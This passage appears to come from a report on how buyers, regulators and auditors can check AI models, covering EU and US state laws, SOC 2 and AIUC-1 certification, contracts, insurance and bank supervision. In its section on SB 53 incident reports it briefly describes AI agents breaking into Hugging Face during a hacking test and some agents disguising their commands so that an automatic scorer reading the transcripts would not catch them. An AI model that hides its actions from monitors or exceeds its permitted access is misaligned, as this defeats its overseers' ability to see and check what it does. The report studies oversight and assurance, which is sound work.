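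The two lists share many items, including the tasks the model is for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the basic architecture, the number of parameters and the technical requirements for using the model. Annex XII also includes some practical information that Annex XI lacks, such as the maximum input size and how the model works with other software, which a retailer would need to build a refund agent.

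Annex XI requires much more detail than Annex XII about how the developer made the model, including training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, computing power and energy use. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, regulators can also get a detailed description of the evaluations, their results, and any adversarial testing, which Annex XII does not require.

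Article 53 gives businesses one broader right, which is to receive enough information from the developer for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A retailer could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing how often it makes mistakes. The developer could answer that a general description is enough, or that the details are trade secrets, since Article 53 protects confidential business information in the documents for customers. Regulators can receive trade secrets because they must keep them confidential.

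If the retailer builds its own agent and runs it under its own name, it counts as the provider of an AI system and can ask the model's developer for the Annex XII information. If it buys a finished agent from a software company, that company can ask instead, and the retailer depends on the company choosing to share what it learns.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code includes a standard documentation form that marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses building on the model, so customers can see what information their supplier should be able to give them. Signatories publish contact details for requests, and they normally have to supply more information within 14 days if a business needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. In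 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, so neither promised to use the form.

The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report must include random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations, so a regulator can check whether the test resembled real misuse and whether the outputs were marked sensibly. The public gets at most a summary of the report, which the signatory has to publish only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

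The Commission can test a general-purpose model itself as well as review documents about it. It can request access through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties are for large developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets out what these large developers must publish.

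The first document is a safety framework, in which the developer must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them, uses outside assessors, protects its model from theft, and responds to incidents. The developer must also follow the framework. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the framework to be strict, so a developer that sets lax thresholds and sticks to them complies.

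The second is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as one. All developers covered by the law must give basic information, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could probably meet that last requirement by naming METR and describing its role in a few sentences.

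The developer's framework also defines what counts as a substantial modification. The faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August 2025 were in Anthropic's servers and software, and the models hadn't changed. A developer could have similar faults today without having to publish a new transparency report.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

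SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers can't mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks either. But if a developer falsely claims that its model answers 96% of refund questions correctly, the retailer would have to rely on contract law or general rules on misleading claims.

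Only California's attorney general can sue under the state's transparency rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while a violation of the EU's rules could bring a fine of up to $600 million, or 3%. A developer that breaks several of California's rules could pay more, and the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine. Even so, the penalties are small enough that a company could treat them as a minor expense.

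### Redactions and summaries

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to keep private what other laws require. In the published version, they must describe the character of what they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without giving away the secret. They must keep the full text for five years.

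Suppose a developer writes that its monitor catches 60% of planted violations, and explains that a new training technique makes the model's reasoning hard to follow. It could black out the details of the technique and add a note that it had removed a description of a training method to protect a trade secret, so readers would know roughly what was missing. It couldn't lawfully remove the 60% figure just because it was embarrassing.

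These rules are better than allowing unexplained redactions, but they are easy to avoid. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a developer can leave the 60% out of the summary and have nothing to redact or explain. The law doesn't list sample sizes, failed attempts or test conditions among the things a summary must contain. A summary that left out enough of them might count as misleading, but someone would first have to know what was missing.

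Nobody checks redactions before publication, and the law doesn't require developers to send the state the unredacted version. The five-year rule would help the attorney general in a later investigation, but it covers the text that was removed and not the logs behind it. An investigator might recover the missing figure and still be unable to confirm it.

### Incident reports and the Hugging Face attack

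Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. State law exempts these reports from public records requests.

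When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's four definitions of a critical safety incident help to explain this:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
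- A catastrophic risk actually leads to harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth is closer, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had disguised their commands because they expected the automatic scorer to read the transcripts. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so OpenAI hadn't designed it to provoke deception. The state might still reasonably have decided that small-scale cheating on a test didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

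However the law is read, requiring reports only after deaths, injuries or signs of approaching catastrophe will miss most incidents that could have served as warnings. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027. If it contains very few, that may be due more to the law's narrow definition of an incident than to how safely the models behaved.

The EU's Code of Practice sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Signatories have between two and 15 days to make an initial report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might have to be reported even if no one was injured.

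Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since he wrote both bills. But OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also wants a stronger law now and asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

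### Whistleblowers

SB 53's new whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate.

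If a developer punishes an employee who reported a problem and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and report to directors every quarter.

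According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who builds the refund agent and notices that the company has lied in its transparency report might not be covered. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, so the engineer might have some protection under that law.

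OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows another limit of the law. At least some of them may have been covered employees, given their work on the Hugging Face investigation. But the law doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, customers or journalists. An employee who thinks a system card is misleading can safely tell the attorney general, but takes a risk by telling the retailer that relies on it.

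### How SB 53 has worked so far

In *Trust but Verify*, a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examined SB 53 a year after it passed. They describe its approach as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur if they wait for proof. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can use to check their claims and write better rules.

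The study calls the law a critical first step, but says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. California also still has to make basic choices about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by importance. Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. One is now at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

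Publication has already let outsiders do some checking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group could make this accusation because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework. Anyone can compare the promises with the documents published at release, without confidential access. It is harder to determine whether OpenAI broke the law, because a framework may leave room for interpretation and only the attorney general can bring a case.

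On November 18 the Governor of California announced recommendations that go well beyond disclosure (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Legislators would have to turn most of these proposals into law. Gillian Hadfield, who joined Freedman in arguing for licensed outside verifiers, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations.

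Newsom had already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Both could make it easier for a retailer to find a qualified assessor, but neither gives the assessor a right to see a developer's files just because a customer asks.

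The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes the more cautious view that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The concern is fair, since a required test could be out of date within months. But a disclosure law is useful only if someone can use what developers disclose, and outsiders can't learn much from summaries without sample sizes. California could require better summaries without prescribing any particular test.

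### New York and Illinois

New York has opened registration for large developers ahead of the RAISE Act's start on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Like California's SB 53, it will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but they will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

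A shorter deadline gets information to regulators sooner, but the first report may be wrong. OpenAI's staff took weeks to connect the warning signs in its network with the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents after more than a month. Regulators will need updates as well as a quick first account. Developers that operate in both states will presumably follow New York's deadline for incidents that qualify under both laws.

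Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Senate Bill 315, signed in July, takes effect at the start of 2027 and that the audits begin in 2028. Until then, developers mostly have to describe their own safety work, and regulators and outsiders have to find any mistakes.

Like the internal audits that Gomez and colleagues studied, a yearly audit is better suited to checking a developer's procedures than its models, because several models may come out between audits. Customers may already have stopped using some of those models by the time the auditor finishes. A federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could also change state requirements before then. SB 53, for example, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

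## What a business customer can obtain under contract

A retailer choosing a model for its refund agent can ask for more than a system card, and it has the most influence before it signs the contract. The review usually starts with the supplier's public trust page. The retailer then accepts a confidentiality agreement to read audit reports, sends a questionnaire, negotiates the contract, and checks the agent's work once it is live. Most of the evidence it collects is about the security of its data, with very little about whether the agent will refund the right amount.

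### Trust pages and the documents behind them

A trust page lists a supplier's certificates and lets customers request documents. Anyone can view OpenAI's certificate for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, on its *Trust Portal*, but customers have to log in to read its latest SOC 2 Type II report, which covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products, and customers can request copies through its portal.

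The names are easy to confuse, and only the last document in this table involves independent tests of how an AI agent behaves.

| Document | Who examines | Against what | Period | Does anyone examine the model's accuracy or safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I report | Certified public accountants | Criteria for security and up to four other subjects | One date | No |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Certified public accountants | The same criteria | Several months to a year | No |
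| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Requirements for how a company manages AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Only whether the company has a process for it |
| Penetration test summary | Security testers the supplier hires | An agreed scope | The days or weeks of the test | Usually not |
| Standard security questionnaire | The supplier itself | A published list of questions | The date of the answers | Rarely |
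| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor, plus the scheme's own testers | 51 requirements for AI agents | Yearly review, with tests at least every quarter | Yes, for the agent they tested |

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* explains that accountants examine the controls a service company has over its customers' data. A control might be a rule that employees lose access to customer files on the day they leave. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period. SOC 2 auditors normally give reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two standard levels, so the customer gets a firm conclusion, but only about those controls.

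Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. OpenAI's latest report covers all of these except processing integrity, the category closest to reliability, which concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time. An auditor assessing processing integrity still wouldn't grade the model's answers, but might check whether requests reach the right servers, which some requests at Anthropic failed to do in August 2025.

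An audit report also covers only certain dates and systems. OpenAI's audit period ended 11 days before its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The security alert of June 27 fell within the period, but it arose from a hacking test, and OpenAI says the audit covered its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) and ChatGPT business products. A buyer could therefore read a clean report without learning anything about the most serious security failure of the year.

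Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, an independent guide, advises buyers to spend most of their time on section 4 of a SOC 2 report, which lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, meaning controls that didn't work as described. If the report is more than a year old, the guide also suggests asking for a "bridge letter", in which the supplier states, without an auditor's check, whether anything important has changed since the audit.

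The retailer can see a different version of the report depending on where it buys. Salesforce, whose software includes OpenAI's models, offers the report to its own customers, but the version listed on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page covers only January to June 2025. The terms on that page treat the report as OpenAI's trade secret. The retailer may use it only to evaluate OpenAI's services, and may show it only to employees who need it and have signed confidentiality agreements. It would need OpenAI's written consent to share the report with an outside consultant or an insurer, who might be better at interpreting it.

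Software companies now sell tools that promise faster and cheaper SOC reports, and the Journal of Accountancy says some accountants fear this will lower quality and damage the whole service. A buyer should at least look up the firm that signed the report. The criteria for these reports are also due to be revised. KPMG expects the new version to cover AI, but it may cover only how a company controls its use of AI, and not whether a model's answers are right.

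An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's system for managing AI, including who is responsible, how the company assesses risks, and how it handles problems. OpenAI's certificate extends to its consumer and business products and models. Anthropic rightly lists its certificate separately from its pre-release model testing. A certification body could confirm that a developer has a procedure for setting pass marks and recording results, and the developer could follow that procedure and still sell a model that gets 6% of refunds wrong. The retailer should still ask for the certificate's scope and for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company adopted and explains why it left others out.

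Penetration testers try to break into a supplier's systems with its permission. Suppliers rarely release the full results, because they might help an attacker, but many release a summary. The transport software company ioki, for example, offers one that includes the scope, method and main findings. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page, independent testers regularly attack its infrastructure. These tests could show whether a stranger can steal the retailer's customer records from a server, but finding out whether a stranger can talk the refund agent into sending money normally takes a different sort of test.

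### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025 to fill that gap. The standard's 51 requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for it. Auditors review the company's controls every year, and technical testing takes place at least quarterly.

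According to Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, AIUC first works with the company to fix gaps in its policies or software. It then tests the agent in production for false statements, data leaks, unsafe use of tools, and vulnerability to hidden instructions meant to hijack it. Finally, an independent auditor decides whether the company meets the standard. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an auditor, adds that the process includes reviewing production code, settings and logs, and that the testing uses thousands of hostile prompts. Both firms earn money from these audits, but the procedure goes well beyond SOC 2. In other audits, the work may be divided. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, includes only the audit of operational controls.

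Suppose testers send a retailer's AI refund agent 3,000 hostile prompts and it complies with 30. That 1% failure rate is useful if the retailer worries about fraud, but it doesn't indicate how often the agent misreads an honest complaint, because the testers chose the prompts to cause trouble. A certificate alone wouldn't include the failure rate, so the retailer should ask for the results, including what the testers counted as a failure.

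The retailer should also check whose agent the certificate covers. If a software company sells it a finished refund agent with a certificate, the evidence applies fairly directly, at least until somebody changes the returns policy or connects a new tool. If the retailer builds its own agent on a developer's model, a certificate for one of the developer's agents is little evidence of how the retailer's agent will behave.

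AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it, runs the tests, and offers insurance for certified agents through the Lloyd's of London market. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder and a Schellman executive, argues that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". It should help if AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails, but the effect depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than the insurers behind it. AIUC also gains a customer each time an agent passes.

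Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, argues in *Schellman CEO* that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. In Desai's view, buyers need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. AIUC-1 partly answers this objection by giving the final decision to a separate auditor, but the auditor relies on tests run by the company that helped fix the gaps. Desai also reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now jointly offer a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification. This would give a buyer evidence about both the supplier's data controls and an agent's behaviour.

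### The questionnaire

Large buyers send suppliers long lists of questions, and suppliers answer many of them in advance. StackPosture, a site that tracks suppliers' certificates, reports that OpenAI's portal has a completed copy of a standard questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. This saves time, but the supplier writes the answers itself and nobody independent has to check them.

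There is little survey evidence on what buyers of AI models ask for or how often they get it. The templates in circulation suggest buyers mostly ask about security. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack* begins with a request for the supplier's SOC 2 Type II report, followed by questions about where the training data came from and how customers can opt out of training. A retailer could send the whole list and still not know the model's error rate.

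Questions would be more useful if they were narrow enough for the supplier to answer with a number or a refusal. For example, a customer could ask whether the developer has tested this version on customer-service tasks involving payments, how many tasks the test included, how many the model got wrong, and whether the developer set the pass mark beforehand.

The retailer should then get the important answers written into the contract. Many business contracts have an "entire agreement" clause, under which earlier statements, including emails and questionnaire answers, don't count as promises. After signing such a contract, the retailer may not be able to rely on a salesperson's 96% figure.

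### What the contract promises

Standard terms put most of the risk of wrong answers on the customer. The business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in 2025 made customers responsible for checking whether outputs were accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. Neither company promised that outputs would be correct. Both limited their liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year. Suppliers revise these terms often and negotiate with large customers, so a buyer needs to read the version it is offered.

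Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 a year for the model. Its agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and overpays on 1% of them by an average of $80. That comes to $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year. Even if the developer were liable, the cap would leave the retailer $36,000 short. Since the terms don't promise accuracy, the retailer would probably recover nothing.

Uptime promises are more definite. In 2025 OpenAI offered 99.9% uptime to customers who bought reserved capacity, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. But uptime measures only whether the service responds. When Anthropic's systems sent requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, customers still got answers, and under a badly worded uptime clause, all of those answers would have counted as successes. A retailer could also ask for a quality measure, such as the pass rate on a fixed set of its own past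 complaints. Suppliers will resist because the result also depends on the retailer's instructions and tools. That objection is reasonable, but both sides could agree to keep the instructions and tools fixed for the test.

Both developers let API customers choose a dated version of a model, so a new release doesn't immediately change the agent, and the retailer's own test results stay valid for longer. But a fixed version didn't protect customers from the August 2025 faults. The contract would need to cover changes to filters and serving software as well as to the model, at least where the supplier expects them to affect answers.

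Fixed versions also expire. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly available model. In that time the retailer would have to test the replacement against the old version on each task, fix whatever had got worse, and retrain the staff who review the agent's decisions. That is feasible for one refund agent, but a company with fifty agents might want six months.

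Customers have firmer rights to hear about data breaches than about bad answers. EU and UK data protection law requires a supplier that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to report a breach without undue delay. If the same supplier finds that its model has been miscalculating refunds for a week, the customer needs a contract clause to be sure of being told. A good clause would state what counts as a material drop in quality, how soon the supplier must report it, and whether the notice must include the dates and the share of that customer's requests affected. A single figure for all customers, like the "small percentage" on Anthropic's status page, doesn't help a customer work out which refunds to recheck.

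Data protection law requires AI suppliers to allow audits of how they handle a customer's personal data, and many usually satisfy this requirement by offering their SOC 2 report. This right doesn't cover the developer's test results. A retailer is unlikely to get a general right to inspect those, since thousands of customers might want the same. It could reasonably ask for the records of its own agent's requests and for a named contact who must explain any failure.

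Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, mostly concern intellectual property. In their 2025 terms, both companies promised, with conditions, to defend business customers against copyright lawsuits over the model's output. This protection is valuable to a publisher, but a retailer whose agent wrongly refused a refund would have to defend itself.

### Checks during use

Because the contract promises so little about accuracy, the retailer has to measure accuracy itself. Suppose its staff recheck 200 randomly chosen refunds a week and the usual error rate is 6%. They should find about 12 errors, though anything from 5 to 19 would be normal. If the error rate doubled, they would find about 24 and probably notice within a week. If it rose to 7%, they would miss the change, because the expected 14 errors is well within the normal range. To measure the error rate to within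 one percentage point, they would have to recheck more than 2,000 refunds.

The sample has to be random because customers complain when they get too little money but rarely when they get too much.

Staff can also rerun a fixed set of old complaints every night. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the answers points to the model or its servers rather than to a change in the customers. A rare or brief fault may still go undetected, as the routing fault did at Anthropic.

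### When insurance can stand in for evidence

Insurance can replace some evidence about a model if the possible loss is only money, has a rough upper limit and clearly falls within the policy. Incorrect refunds nearly meet these conditions, so a retailer that can insure against them cheaply may not need to know exactly why the model fails.

The price of insurance can also be evidence of how much the retailer's agent is likely to overpay, but only if the insurer tested that agent. An insurer that charges $30,000 a year to cover the agent's overpayments presumably expects to pay out less than that on average. If it based the price on industry averages, it knows no more about the agent than the retailer does.

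Some insurers test the AI systems they cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a startup, began offering a policy through Lloyd's that pays when an AI system does worse than it did at the start. The system's starting performance has to be measured, but it doesn't have to be perfect. If a retailer's AI agent got 94% of refunds right when the policy began and later falls to 85%, the insurer may pay for losses from the drop. The retailer still bears the losses from the 6% of refunds the agent got wrong from the start.

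Ordinary business insurance is less certain to cover losses involving AI. Many policies don't mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the customer to argue about coverage after a loss, and others exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. A retailer should check for such wording each time it renews a policy.

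American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The gaps matter more to a buyer than the growth figure, which is less alarming than it sounds because hardly anyone was selling generative AI in 2021.

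Small losses can also fall below a policy's deductible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. Few companies would file an insurance claim for that amount. If the retailer's policy has a $10,000 deductible and treats each month's $8,000 of overpayments as a separate loss, the insurer would pay nothing. If the policy treats a year of overpayments with one cause as a single loss, the insurer would pay $86,000 of the $96,000. The definition of a single loss therefore deserves more attention than the coverage limit.

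Insurance often excludes fines, and it can't restore the time a customer loses arguing with an AI system. It is also a poor substitute for evidence about severe risks, where losses could exceed any policy's coverage.

### US federal buyers

The US government buys enough to change the terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of its purchasing, has written a clause for contracts that involve large language models. It took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after public comment. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, set out what it requires:

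- The seller must report within seven calendar days any material change that materially degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, weakens its safeguards or increases bias.
- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- It must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
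- The government can run automated tests of the model for truthfulness, safety, bias and anything else it chooses.
- The government can suspend use of the model at any time.
- If the seller's ordinary terms conflict with the clause, the clause wins.

The clause applies when the government sends data to a model or gets data from it, and the model is a material part of the purchase. It mostly does not cover contractors that use AI only for their own internal work.

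The retailer would want most of these terms. Standard contracts don't promise seven days' notice of a drop in performance, and the right to test lets the government produce its own evidence and rely less on the seller's. But the accuracy term only requires the contractor to make an effort, so an agency that gets a wrong answer would have to show that the contractor hadn't tried hard enough. That could be difficult without seeing how the developer trained and tested the model. The notice rule also depends on the seller noticing the change, which took Anthropic weeks in August 2025.

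Government contractors must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data, and collect attestations from them. If a software company sells an AI agent built on another company's model to a government agency, the model's developer may have obligations even though it has no contract with the agency. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final version largely does this. A retailer buying the same agent would usually have to rely on whatever terms the software company had negotiated with the developer.

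Sellers won some changes to the clause. After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and capped what a contractor must pay towards decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft already let contractors keep trade secrets out of the required documents. The final version is more favourable to the government on suspension, which the June draft had tied to unresolved performance problems. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The clause is only weeks old, and there is no record yet of an agency using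 it against a seller.

Private buyers can copy the notice clause from government contracts. A small retailer probably won't get a supplier to accept it, but a supplier that has already agreed to seven-day notice in a government contract can't easily claim that such notice is impossible.

### Banks

Banks have a different source of influence, their supervisors' questions. A bank can tell a supplier that an examiner will want to see certain documents. The rules behind those questions have been changing quickly and are softer than suppliers may assume.

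In April 2026 three US federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The new guidance, published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers validating models that banks buy from suppliers. Validation includes checking that a model's design makes sense and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators called novel and rapidly evolving. It may therefore lead a bank to question the supplier of its credit-scoring models but not the developer of its chatbot.

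The guidance isn't enforceable either, and the OCC states that a bank won't face criticism merely for not following it. KPMG explains that a bank can still face criticism if poor risk management leads to unsafe or unsound practices or a violation of law. A bank that lets an unvalidated agent move customers' money would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. OCC (2026) calls these technologies "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order, though the framework also covers ordinary chatbots. Its main principle is that controls should increase with the consequences of failure, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a bank's refund agent would deserve close attention. The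 framework groups supplier risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance", which it describes as evidence that controls keep working. It guides examiners' judgement and creates no new right to a developer's files.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners were already asking about AI by the summer, and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) found regulators stepping up their efforts in October. *SR 26-2 regulates your models not your AI agents*, a blog post by CIMCON, which sells risk software, says the questions focus on whether an AI system can reach data it shouldn't, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. None of these questions is about how often the system is wrong. CIMCON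 adds that a supplier's tool may run on another company's model, and that most banks' procedures weren't built to cover suppliers that far removed.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone into more detail. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The published list is useful to small banks because they can send a supplier the document requests before an examiner arrives, and the supplier will get the same requests from many customers at once.

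Federal regulators are also rewriting their general guidance on suppliers. Their September proposal would replace the 2023 version with less prescriptive guidance, adapted to each bank and each supplier relationship. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) stresses that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal isn't binding, and the 2023 guidance stands until the regulators finish. They have extended the deadline for comments to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period* (2026). Less paperwork could help banks concentrate on the suppliers that matter, but a bank may find it harder to insist on a document that its regulator no longer lists.

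Even regulated buyers can struggle to get information from a powerful supplier. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators criticised some of the companies that run banks' basic account systems for giving banks little transparency and disrupting their checks. Banks have bought from these companies for decades. An AI developer with few serious competitors and far more customers outside banking has even less need to please a community bank.

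The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) asks regulators to support common standards and certification so that banks don't each have to repeat the same review. It also considers a longer-term option, the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal regulators examine certain companies that provide services to banks. Under that law, examiners could see records that no single bank could get by negotiating. But their findings would count as confidential supervisory information, and the association lists the limits on sharing such information as a separate problem.

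## What an outside audit can establish at each level of access

A retailer is unlikely to negotiate access to a developer's files, but an auditor can sometimes read them in confidence and publish a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that some safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive.

Suppose an auditor examines the developer's claim that its model gets 96% of refund questions right. The auditor first identifies the model version, set of questions and date that the claim covers. The auditor then reads the logs, reruns 100 of the 500 questions, and asks the staff how many times they ran the test. The auditor might publicly report that the logs support the 96% figure, that the rerun gave 95%, that the version tested was the one on sale on June 1, and that the audit did not examine the filters.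 The rerun alone has a margin of error of about four points, so the comparison with the logs provides most of the evidence.

The retailer knows what the auditor did and did not do, so it can use this conclusion without seeing any of the questions. A conclusion that said only "We found the company's testing satisfactory" would be nearly useless. If the developer removed part of the auditor's text, readers also need to know whether the conclusion depended on the removed part.

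### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. Each level adds to the access given at the one below. The group estimates the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
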